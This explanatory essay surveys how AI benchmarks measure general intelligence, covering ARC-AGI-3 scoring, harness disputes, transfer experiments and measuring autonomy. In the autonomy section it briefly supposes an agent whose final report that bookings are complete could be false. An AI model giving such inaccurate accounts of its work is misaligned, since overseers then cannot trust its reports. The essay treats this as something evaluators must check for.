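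*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, uses four scales instead. At the end of August, days before Astra came out, the best models were ahead of every human group, including committees of experts, on scientific knowledge. They were roughly level with a skilled generalist on long computer tasks. On abstract puzzles, they were probably ahead of the average person but behind the experts, although four of the analysis's ten runs put them below the average person too. The fourth scale covers older question-answering tests that nobody had given to the newest models. These estimates are all uncertain because only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had a score.

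A common factor is good enough to rank most AI models, at least on the kinds of tasks that developers train for, but it can't be used to judge whether any of them has reached human generality. That judgment requires human scores on each kind of task and a decision about whether, for instance, knowing more science than any expert makes up for being worse at puzzles.

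## What is the case for an open, changing, multimodal benchmark?

Every list of tasks so far has left out something that matters, and developers can prepare for whatever is on it. Some researchers therefore want the field to agree on a procedure for producing tasks rather than on the tasks. Exam boards work similarly. Candidates know the syllabus and the rules, but the questions are new each year.

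The argument starts from the claim, which Legg also makes, that no list of tasks can be complete. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) applies this claim to language models, which people already use in too many ways for a fixed benchmark to represent. Many tasks people face involve pictures, speech or video, so a fair sample would be multimodal.

Developers will also fit their systems to any fixed sample, even without cheating. Xu and Ren (2022), in *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI*, describe a "trap of developers' experience". A developer watches a system fail at a problem, works out why and changes the system. The system now solves the problem, but the developer deserves part of the credit, and the change may not help with anything else. Keeping the problem secret until the first test only delays this, because developers need to study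 the system's failures to improve it.

A benchmark needs to keep changing because developers can study a fixed sample of tasks and raise their scores on it. Without that problem, a tester who couldn't list every task could still draw one good sample and stop, as a pollster does. Using a procedure to produce tasks still involves choosing a task distribution, because any procedure makes some tasks more likely than others. But rival companies may find it easier to agree on a procedure before they know whose system it will favour.

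### The living benchmark

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the Levels of AGI, argues that a test of AGI should be a "living benchmark", with a framework for "generating and agreeing upon new tasks".

Their scale separates performance from generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, counts as "superhuman" but narrow. ChatGPT in 2023 was general but only "emerging", which means equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. Between "emerging" and "superhuman", a "competent" system does at least as well as 50% of skilled adults, an "expert" system 90%, and an "exceptional" system 99%.

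The paper rests on six principles:

1. Judge what a system can do, not how it does it. AGI therefore doesn't require consciousness.
2. Measure both generality and performance.
3. Require mental tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones.
4. Judge what a system could do, whether or not anyone has put it to work.
5. Choose tasks that resemble those people value outside the test, even if they are hard to mark automatically. (This is ecological validity.)
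6. Define stages on the way to AGI, not just an end point.

Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark, which they thought would need people from many organisations and disciplines. They left open which tasks to include, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some should be compulsory. Their statements about the pass mark are not quite consistent. They say testers can assume that a system has the required generality if it passes "the majority" of the tasks, but also that the required share will probably be very high, though below 100%. They also apply the rule from Legg's test that failing at something people can typically do is enough to rule a system out, which, taken literally, leaves almost no room for failure.

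### Seven criteria

Feng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Are We From AGI*, give a more detailed specification.

| Heading | Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Diversity | Many examples, fields and formats |
| Comprehensiveness | Generality | Tasks similar to familiar ones but unseen |
| Fairness | Unbiasedness | No preference for one area of knowledge |
| Fairness | Dynamism | Changing content, so that memorised answers don't help |
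| Fairness | Openness | Results that others can repeat and interpret, with a balance of public and hidden data |
| Efficiency | Autonomy | Little human labour in running the test |
| Efficiency | Low variance | Reliable results from few trials |

They also want tests of whether a system can combine vision, language and other sensory data, which is the multimodal part of the case.

"Autonomy" here describes the test procedure. In OpenAI's charter and most other writing about AGI, it describes how far a system pursues a goal without people taking steps for it, correcting it or approving its actions. A multiple-choice exam marked by a computer is a highly autonomous test, but it provides almost no evidence of how a system would cope alone for a week. A good test of that might need a roomful of people to play customers, which would make the test itself less autonomous.

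### Two meanings of "dynamic" and four of "open"

Feng and colleagues' "dynamism" concerns how organisers replace a benchmark's tasks or generate new ones over time. LiveBench, an example given in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), takes its questions from recent material, but each question stays the same while a system answers it. In a changing environment, the situation changes while the system is acting, for example when a price rises or another player moves. The 2012 AGI roadmap called for a "dynamic and open" environment, in a list that *Language Tasks and Language Games* (2019) reproduces.

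A benchmark can test systems in a changing environment without adding new tasks over time, and vice versa. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), for example, tests AI agents in changing environments but freezes its tasks once they are validated. Adding new tasks makes memorised answers less useful, while a changing environment can show whether a system detects that its plan no longer works.

"Open" has at least four meanings:

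- **Published tasks:** anyone can read them, as with the public part of GDPval.
- **Inspectable scoring:** outsiders can check how a system earned its score, even if the tasks are secret.
- **Shared governance:** people outside the organisation that runs the test help decide what goes into it.
- **Open-ended tasks:** there is no fixed set of problems or acceptable answers.

A company could keep an endless supply of open-ended tasks private, and an international committee could run a secret exam. Even an "open world" can be closed in another sense. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) discusses AI agents that build open-world 3D environments and notes that testers can still limit, reset and inspect the building process.

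Shared governance probably matters most for an agreed test of AGI, because rival companies have to accept the result, but it is the least developed part of the proposals. Morris and colleagues ask for a way to agree on new tasks but don't describe one, and Feng and colleagues apply "openness" only to procedures and data.

### An artificial world and a yearly event

To avoid the trap, Xu and Ren propose having a computer generate whole worlds. Each world starts with positive and negative objects scattered in space. The program generates laws for how they affect one another, for instance by choosing the numbers in an equation at random. Objects combine into larger ones with their own laws. The lowest-level laws could stay fixed while the higher-level ones keep changing, much as the weather changes while the physics of particles stays the same.

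The AI system controls a body in this world and perceives its surroundings at limited resolution. Each problem sets a target state, and the system has to find actions that lead there from the present state. It scores more if it needs fewer observations and less time. When the laws change, the tester records how far the system's rate of scoring drops, how quickly it recovers and how high it gets. Xu and Ren combine these three measurements into a single number but don't specify the formula.

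Developers may inspect everything afterwards, since the next world will have different laws. They may also build in knowledge of how the program generates worlds. Xu and Ren think this is harmless because our world resembles one that the program might generate, so a system that adapts well to the artificial worlds should also adapt to ours.

The whole design depends on that resemblance, which is doubtful. A system could master many worlds of drifting objects and still be unable to deal with an angry customer. Someone also has to choose the distribution of random laws, which raises the same problem as Legg and Hutter's reference machine. And people might do badly in worlds designed to make their experience useless, so it is unclear what a human-level score would be.

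Xu (2024) later argued in *What Do You Mean by "Open World"?* that evaluating intelligence requires a fully open world, because a partially open one encourages skills specific to its problems. Xu and Ren had left the formal definition and the software to future work, and no working version seems to have appeared.

Metaculus planned a more practical annual test of the most general AI systems available, using new tasks that it would not reveal to developers in advance. This was meant to measure what Chollet calls "developer-aware generalization", the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met before. The event would rank systems by generality and give forecasters a question they could settle within a year.

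One commenter feared that a well-publicised score would encourage developers to chase it and so speed up AI progress, a worry shared by at least three people connected with the research group Rethink Priorities. Metaculus replied that the concern was valid and that it should consider the consequences before going ahead. A commenter on Metaculus' *Annual AGI benchmarking event* asked how testers could keep their tasks private when they had to send them through a company's servers. The event doesn't seem to have taken place.

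Metaculus started a series of quarterly forecasting contests for AI programs in 2024. It planned 250 to 500 yes-or-no questions for each contest, all about events whose outcomes were not yet known, so there were no answers to leak. Metaculus was still running the series when it invited entries for spring 2026 in *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting*. This is an excellent way to refresh a test of forecasting, but few other abilities can be tested with questions whose answers become known only later.

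In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) have come closer to a general living benchmark. They want to sample from all the games people could invent and enjoy, weighted by how likely people are to create and spread them. They filtered 7,500 games from Apple's App Store and Steam down to 100. An AI model wrote a simplified version of each, and human players tried it and asked for changes. A new game took about 30 minutes to produce. The best model they tested scored 8.5% of the human median, but the models date from 2025, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones.

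So a procedure can produce new tasks with little effort. But the filters favoured games that people can play within a few minutes and with little specialised knowledge, which ruled out poker, for example. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that they have so far covered only casual digital games, a small part of what they set out to sample.

### Where the criteria conflict

Publishing tasks lets outsiders find mistakes in them but also lets developers train on them. Ying and colleagues publish 10% of their games and keep the rest private. Separating the meanings of "open" helps a little, since a tester can publish the scoring rules and share control of the test while keeping the tasks secret.

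Changing the tasks makes it harder to compare scores over time. In the United States, the National Assessment of Educational Progress appeared to show a steep fall in reading ability between 1984 and 1986. Zwick (1992) reports that the fall resulted partly from changes to the test itself, including changes in order. Andrew Ho, a testing expert at Harvard, says that testers who change their measure lose their basis for measuring progress, but those who don't may no longer be measuring what students currently learn. The programme responded by keeping a long-term test, with reading results going back to 1970–71, alongside a main test that it updated. But the two trend lines "do not quite match up", according to NAGB, the programme's governing board.

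AI testers can do something similar. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends combining a stable set of tasks with new, hidden ones. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends running some of the same systems on the old and new versions of a benchmark. Suppose an older system scores 70% on the 2026 edition and a newer one scores 75% on the 2027 edition. If the older system scores 80% on the 2027 edition, the tasks have become easier and the newer system is worse, even though 75% is higher than 70%. The comparison works only if the older system is still available and unchanged, so a model that testers can download is a safer choice than one its owner can update or withdraw.

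Realistic tasks also tend to be long and expensive, so a benchmark can include fewer of them, which makes it hard to keep variance low. If a system would succeed at half of all such tasks, its score on a random sample of 50 will be off by more than seven percentage points about a third of the time. With 1,000 short questions, the corresponding error is about 1.6 points.

Human judges can mark open-ended work that a program can't, but they disagree. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* says that changing, human-judged tests avoid memorisation and saturation but are subjective because they rely on people's preferences. Google's response was an arena where AI models play strategy games against one another. Games have clear winners, but they are less like the tasks most people care about.

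### The case for narrow tests

Raji and colleagues would stop trying to build a general benchmark and recommend benchmarks for specific practical tasks, along with audits, error analysis and deliberate attempts to make systems fail. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) likewise accepts benchmarks where the task is itself the goal, such as reading X-rays. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) doubts that narrow benchmarks can characterise broader abilities, even in combination.

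An advantage of a narrow test is that its users know what a good score is. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises, but someone planning to eat a wild mushroom would want perhaps 99%. Neither user could tell from an average of the two scores whether the result they need is accurate enough.

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) raises a particular problem for living benchmarks. A system that does well on legal questions may be good at legal reasoning in general, or only at questions that come with the relevant text. Both explanations fit the scores, and more questions written by the same rule may never show which is correct. The difference appears when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires finding the current law. A benchmark could therefore produce new questions forever, prevent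 memorisation completely and still measure only a narrow ability.

An employer who needs X-rays read should prefer a stable, well-checked test of reading X-rays. But a claim of AGI is largely about tasks that nobody has set yet. Narrow tests can refute that claim by exposing an important failure, but passing them is weaker evidence for it, because the developers may have prepared for each one. As a partial remedy, Reynolds suggests checking whether a result holds up on a new family of tasks. For a living benchmark, that would mean using several task generators built by people who don't work together, since a knack for one generator's questions would be less likely to help with the others.

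## What does a benchmark need in order to measure transfer to new tasks?

*Transfer* means doing better on new tasks because of what one learned on other tasks. Someone who can drive a car, for instance, usually learns to drive a van quickly. An AGI would need a lot of transfer, since nobody can train it in advance for tasks that don't exist yet. But a high score on an ordinary benchmark is weak evidence of transfer, because a system can also score well after training on very similar tasks.

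In 2019 OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, beat the world champions after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. When OpenAI let the public play against it, within days some players found ways to beat it repeatedly. François Chollet discussed this case in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the 2019 paper that introduced the first ARC puzzles. The program played superbly in situations it had practised, but an unfamiliar strategy could defeat it.

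### Chollet's measure

Chollet argues that a system can owe its skill to two things besides intelligence. One is its "priors", meaning whatever it knew before it met the task. The other is "experience", the practice it has had since. Chollet also distinguishes four degrees of generalisation:

- **None:** a noughts-and-crosses program that stores the right move for every position never meets anything new.
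- **Local:** a spam filter handles new emails of a familiar kind.
- **Broad:** a system copes with a wide family of tasks, including situations its developers didn't foresee. A robot that passed the coffee test would belong here.
- **Extreme:** a system copes with tasks that have only abstract similarities to anything it has met. People are the only example he gives.

His measure of intelligence rewards skill that a system gains from little knowledge and little practice. In simplified form:

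intelligence = average over tasks of [value of the skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

- The *value of the skill* combines the level of skill that the system reaches with how much the tester cares about the task.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of a good solution that the practice material doesn't give away.
- *Priors* are the share of the solution that the system contained at the start.
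- *Experience* is the amount of relevant information it took in while practising, on the same scale.

Suppose two systems reach the same standard at a newly invented card game, where the skill has a value of 1 and the generalisation difficulty is 0.8. Both start with priors of 0.2, but the first needs experience of 0.2 and the second needs 0.6. The first scores (1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 + 0.2) = 2 and the second scores (1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 + 0.6) = 1. If the first system had in fact already studied a similar game, so that its priors were really 0.6, its score would also be 1.

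Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system. Chollet defines them by the lengths of the shortest possible programs, so they have the same problem as Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. The tester also has to choose the tasks and their values. The formula is more useful as a guide to test design, where it implies four requirements:

1. The tasks must be new to the system and to its developers.
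2. The tester must state what prior knowledge the tasks call for, and should keep it to things that every test-taker knows.
3. The tester must limit or count the practice.
4. People must do the same tasks under the same conditions, to show how much practice a good learner needs.

Popular video games fail the first requirement. Greg Kamradt, who runs ARC Prize, made this point about Pokémon in a talk summarised by AI Engineer. Models' training data includes a great deal about Pokémon, so a tester can't tell whether a model learned something while playing or during training. Using a newly released game only partly solves this problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model in July 2026, won a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and the training data presumably covered the original.

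### Testing transfer directly

A test that meets all four requirements shows how fast a system learns something new, but not whether its speed comes from what it learned on earlier tasks or from a good learning method it already had. To separate the two, a tester can take two copies of a system, let one practise on other tasks, and then give both the same new tasks. If the practised copy needs 60 moves and the other needs 100, transfer has reduced the number of moves by 40%.

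Alex Nichol and colleagues at OpenAI ran a comparison of this kind in 2018 on levels from the Sonic the Hedgehog video games. One learning program averaged about 1,490 points on new levels when it started from nothing, and about 3,130 when it had first practised on other levels. A second program improved only from about 2,750 to about 2,970. The final scores of the two programs were almost the same, yet the first owed half of its score to transfer and the second owed very little. (People who had practised on the other levels for two hours averaged about 7,440.)

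All the levels had the same hero and similar obstacles, so this was transfer between closely related tasks. A more demanding experiment would train a system on Sonic and then test it on a driving game.

Outsiders can't run the full comparison on commercial models because they can't remove what a model learned in training. They could still try a smaller version, in which one copy of the model plays twenty unfamiliar games and keeps its notes, and then that copy and a fresh one play ten others. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't do this, since its harness carries notes between levels of a game but not between games. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) therefore uses ARC-AGI-3 to study how a system adapts within a task, and the earlier ARC puzzles to study how it applies abstract ideas across tasks.

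Later levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game build on ideas from earlier ones, so a tester could measure transfer within a game. Some copies of an AI system would start at level 4, and the tester would compare their performance on that level with that of copies that had played the first three.

### From puzzles to games without instructions

In versions 1 and 2 of ARC-AGI, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids of at most 30 by 30 cells. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for instance by filling in each enclosed area. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

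Version 1 takes people about 30 seconds per task, but language models scored poorly on it for years. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, scores rose from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Then o3, an early reasoning model that OpenAI had trained on the public practice puzzles, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power.

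Version 2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules and take people about five minutes. Language models that didn't reason before answering scored 0% (ARC Prize, 2025), though at least two people had solved each puzzle. By November 2026 the best score was 95.8%.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* introduced version 3 on 25 March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, which shape the player controls or how to win. AI models learn from the prompt that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win, but not what winning involves. One game takes place in a maze with guards and moving patrols.

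The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says the designers tried to make the games new by avoiding resemblances to existing video games and checking the games against one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions. Only 25 games are public. The other 110 are harder and mostly work in different ways, so practice on the public games should help less with them.

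The games rely on a few priors that almost everybody has: objects persist and collide, some things fall, shapes can be inside one another, and some objects pursue goals. The designers banned letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

For the human baseline, ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game without instructions, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person can solve all of them.

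### How the score works

The score counts the moves that a player needs at first contact with a game, including moves spent finding out how it works. For each completed level:

level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)²

The human figure is the median number of moves among the people who finished that level. The score squares the ratio of human moves to AI moves, so an AI that needs twice as many moves as the person gets 25%. Each level's weight equals its number, so later levels count for more. Here is an invented game with five levels.

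| Level | Human moves | AI moves | Level score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 3 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | Not finished | 0% | 5 | 0.00 |
| **Total** | | | | **15** | **5.53** |

The AI scores 5.53 ÷ 15, or about 37%, although it finished four of the five levels. Finishing the last level at the human pace would raise its score to 70%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

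An AI that beats the human figure can earn slightly more than full marks for a level, which may make up for waste elsewhere, but no game can score above 100%. (The technical report gives the limit for a level as 115%, though its formula allows about 132%.)

A score of 100% is well above what an average person gets, because the baseline leaves out everyone who gave up. OpenAI estimated from the logs of human games that the average tester would score 48%. An AI that scores 60% could therefore be better than most people at these games and still look far from human level.

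*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the score also leaves out internal computation, while every extra exploratory move lowers it. This is a sensible way to measure how much a system learns from each observation, but it ignores financial cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. The human testers cost about $13 per attempt, plus a $5 bonus for each game they solved.

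### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

At the launch in March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, the highest of four leading models. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also stayed below 1% that spring, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 quadrupled that score about two weeks later. In September, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in ARC Prize's "Provider Adapter" harness, which preserves the model's reasoning.

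ARC Prize found that once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. At its highest effort setting, Astra used about half as many moves per level as the human baseline. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

| Model (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | Not reported |
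| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The latest standard-harness scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which covers the results ARC Prize released on 4 December. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7% without naming the harness. Fable 5.2 scores 81.2% with the standard harness, so the higher figure presumably comes from the adapter.

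ARC Prize also runs an annual competition in which teams must publish their solutions and run them offline with limited computing power. In 2026 Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won on version 2 with 91.25%, up from the previous year's winning score of 24%. Tufa Labs won on version 3 with 72.56%, but the $700,000 grand prize for that version went unclaimed.

### The harness dispute

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had finished a Pokémon game and solved open problems in mathematics. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI attributes the low score to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work the game out again from a list of past moves and its own brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness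 also deleted the oldest part.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long histories instead of losing them. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI argues that retained reasoning is part of the system. It trains its models to work this way and uses the same settings in ChatGPT, so a test without those settings measures something few customers use.

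ARC Prize chose its minimal harness partly to test every company's models under the same conditions. It also wanted to keep human ingenuity out of the score. An engineer who knows the games can write software that gives a model hints, and the model then gets credit for the engineer's insight. ARC Prize expects that a real AGI won't need such help.

ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the others. On one game, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another, the model scored 0% with or without it. Neither game was among the original three, so the harness seems to have transferred to one new game but not the other. ARC Prize nevertheless concluded that gains on familiar games don't carry over to unfamiliar ones.

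In his reply to OpenAI, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet sensibly accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use and that nobody developed for the benchmark, but ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark's format. Companies would then use different settings, which he thought acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. Since September, ARC Prize has published both kinds of score.

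The standard harness measures how well a model learns when it has to write down anything it will need later, while the adapter measures how well it learns with the memory its maker provides. The adapter seems fairer for judging whether a system can learn a new game, because the people who set the baseline didn't forget their reasoning after each move. Memory has a very large effect. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, far above its best result in the standard harness.

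The standard harness is still useful for comparing models over time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* observes that many news stories, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% from a different harness. With the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still an enormous gain. But testing every model in the same harness may still favor some models. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness and loses by about two in the adapter, perhaps because OpenAI's models depend more on reasoning that the standard harness discards.

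Scores from harnesses built for the games are harder to interpret. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the model write a game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness, compared with 13.3% with the official harness. The method would probably help with other unfamiliar systems too. But the games were public, and the team reran any game that scored below 80% at a higher setting or with a stronger model and kept the better result, while the human players had only one attempt.

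### General transfer or skill at one family of puzzles?

ARC Prize tested Astra on hidden games with largely different rules from the public ones, so it can't have got its score by memorising the public games. It had to discover the rules while playing, and did so in fewer moves than most people. That is real generalisation, and early 2026 models showed almost none of it on these games.

However, every game uses a small coloured grid that changes only when the player moves, and has fixed rules and a definite way to win. A developer could generate thousands of such games and train a model to explore them efficiently. The model would then do well on hidden games largely because it had practised on similar ones. ARC Prize calls this "domain-specific overfitting" and suspects that something like it happened with versions 1 and 2, whether or not developers intended it.

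A model doesn't need general ability to get a respectable score on the first two versions of ARC-AGI. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model that Vakde trained from scratch for an hour and a half on almost nothing but ARC puzzles. It scored 44% on public puzzles from version 1 but only 7% on version 2. Faisal reports that another small model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on version 2 in 2026. No one would call either model generally intelligent, though these results don't prove that large models succeed in the same way.

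The competition entries for version 3 depended on both the model's ability and the developers' experience. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that ran an open model on a single graphics card and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. The agent tested guesses with short bursts of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Its training used none of the test games, but Frieder credits the result to many separate design and training choices rather than any single one. Tufa Labs, however, told ARC Prize (2026) that hand-made tools had hurt its model in an earlier round and that letting the model improvise worked better.

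Comparing versions gives stronger evidence. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on version 2 and 7.8% on version 3 in the same month. Both versions use coloured grids and rely on much the same prior knowledge, but the model's skill at version 2's puzzles helped it little in version 3's games. Its version 2 score was therefore not proof of general transfer. The harness explains part of the gap, but even with OpenAI's preferred settings, the model scored only 38.3% on the easier public games.

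Astra's results elsewhere are mixed. According to TNW, Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on its general index, the same score as the model it replaced. Astra improved on long pieces of knowledge work and invented fewer facts, but it got worse at customer support for banks and at scientific programming. If the jump on ARC-AGI-3 had come from a large general improvement, Astra's index score would probably have risen too. This isn't conclusive, because most such benchmarks test what a model can already do, and a model that learns better needn't start with better skills.

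The evidence therefore supports only the claim that the best models of late 2026 can learn an unfamiliar grid game from very few moves. To find out whether they learn other things as quickly, a tester would need different kinds of tasks with the same experimental controls, such as learning an invented language or the bookkeeping rules of an imaginary country. The case for general transfer would be much stronger if the models that learn games fastest also learned these tasks fastest, and as fast as people do.

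### Games that people made for one another

AI GameStore, the collection of simplified commercial games described in the previous section, offers more variety. It starts from games that people chose to make and play, whereas ARC-AGI-3 excluded anything that resembled an existing game. Its scores should therefore better reflect the learning that people do in their spare time.

The disadvantage is that nobody controls what players already know. A person who has played one platform game knows to jump over the gaps in the next, and a model may have been trained on a guide to the original game. A good score reflects both this knowledge and learning during play, so it is harder to interpret than a score on ARC-AGI-3.

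The familiar genres would, however, be an advantage in a direct test of transfer. To see how far the benefit of practice extends, a tester could let one copy of a system practise on AI GameStore's puzzle games, then compare it with an unpractised copy on new puzzle games, racing games and a task that isn't a game. New games are quick to produce, so the tester could use enough of them to get a clear answer.

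ARC Prize hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. That would be a harder test for machines, but the human baseline will be a problem because few members of the public could produce an original idea on demand, even though they can work out a grid game in eight minutes. If ARC Prize compares machines with inventors instead, a low score will no longer be evidence that a system falls short of ordinary human intelligence.

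## What does a benchmark need in order to measure autonomy?

A system that learns new tasks quickly may still need someone to watch it all day, in which case an employer would save little by using it. OpenAI's charter therefore includes "highly autonomous" in its definition of AGI, meaning that the system needs little or no human help.

Autonomy is different from capability. A thermostat can run for years without help, but it can only turn the heating on and off. A cautious programmer may make a model ask permission before every command, even if it could do the whole job alone.

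To measure autonomy, a tester can give a system the same tasks with and without a helper who answers questions and corrects mistakes. Suppose system A completes 80 out of 100 tasks with help and 75 without, while system B completes 90 with help and only 40 without. B is the better assistant, but A is the better choice for unsupervised work. The tester should report both scores, not just the difference, because a system that completes only five tasks either way would have a difference of zero.

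### Scales of autonomy

Morris and colleagues, who proposed the Levels of AGI, added a separate scale for autonomy.

| Level | Role of the AI | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A person does everything |
| 1 | Tool | A person controls the task and the AI automates routine parts, such as checking grammar |
| 2 | Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked |
| 3 | Collaborator | The person and the AI work as equals |
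| 4 | Expert | The AI leads, and a person gives guidance or does parts of the work |
| 5 | Agent | The AI works alone |

Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people may still prefer a lower level. The scale therefore describes how a person and a system work together, and the same model can be a consultant at one time and an agent at another. Testers can use the levels as test conditions, for instance by running the same tasks at levels 2, 4 and 5, but not as scores.

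In a 2025 paper on governing AI agents, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel also grade autonomy from none to full. They treat it as one of four properties, along with how much a system can affect its surroundings, how complex its goals are and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. A self-driving taxi is highly autonomous but does only one job, whereas a chatbot can discuss almost anything but waits for the next message. Lassiter and Bent similarly separate autonomy from goal-directed behaviour and from consistency over time. They also cite a study in which some users didn't understand when they had to take over from an agent, so a test with an expert supervisor may overstate how well the agent would do with an ordinary user.

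*Improving AGI Evaluation* (Hawkins, 2025) grades tasks, rather than systems, by how much agency they require. In a low-agency task, the tester names the problem and says what the solution should include. In a medium-agency task, the tester names only the type of problem. In a high-agency task, the tester names a general field and asks the system to find problems and solve them. For example, writing a textbook on a given subject, in a language that has none, requires little agency, while noticing which subjects lack a textbook requires a lot. Research tasks can be graded the same way. A tester could give a system the papers that the Bitcoin white paper built on and ask for something equivalent, or leave it to find both the papers and the gap between them. Hawkins adds that the system's training data must end before the white paper was published, to rule out contamination.

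The grades are hard to apply consistently. In one of Hawkins's examples, a system processes documents according to a job manual whose rules sometimes conflict. The low-agency prompt includes a warning about rules 7 and 42 and an instruction to send some cases to a manager. The high-agency prompt omits both but still includes an instruction to process the documents in the inbox by the manual's rules, so under Hawkins's definitions it is medium agency at most.

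When two rules conflict, as in the example, the right response may be to ask for more information or refer the case to a manager. A tester who simply counted human interventions, treating every question as a failure of autonomy, would reward systems that guess.

### What a test has to vary or record

Suppose a company wants an AI system to organise a two-day staff meeting. The manager could specify the dates, the hotel and the menu, or say only that the sales and engineering teams should get to know each other. To measure its autonomy, a tester would give copies of the system the same job with different amounts of detail. If the copies given less detail do worse, the tester knows that the missing detail is the reason, because the job was the same.

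Job length matters because a longer job gives the system more chances to make a mistake. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never repairs a mistake, will finish a 10-step job without error 90% of the time but a 100-step job only 37% of the time. If it caught and fixed half of its mistakes, its success rate on the 100-step job would rise to 61%. So a test of long tasks partly measures whether the system catches and fixes its own mistakes.

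The tester should also record every time a person steps in, and why. Approving a $20,000 payment is a sensible precaution with any organiser, human or machine, but having to point out that the hotel is in the wrong city is evidence that the system can't yet do the job alone.

Things also change during a long job. The hotel may cancel, or the number of guests may double, and a system that works alone has to notice and revise its plan. It also has to find out whether its own actions worked. If a booking site shows "processing", the rooms may or may not be reserved, and the system's final report that everything is booked could be false, so the tester has to check the bookings directly.

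No existing test varies all of these things. The most widely cited one varies the length of the task.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit research group, measures the length of tasks a model can complete by itself. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR (2026) increased their number from 170 to 228 in January.

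METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

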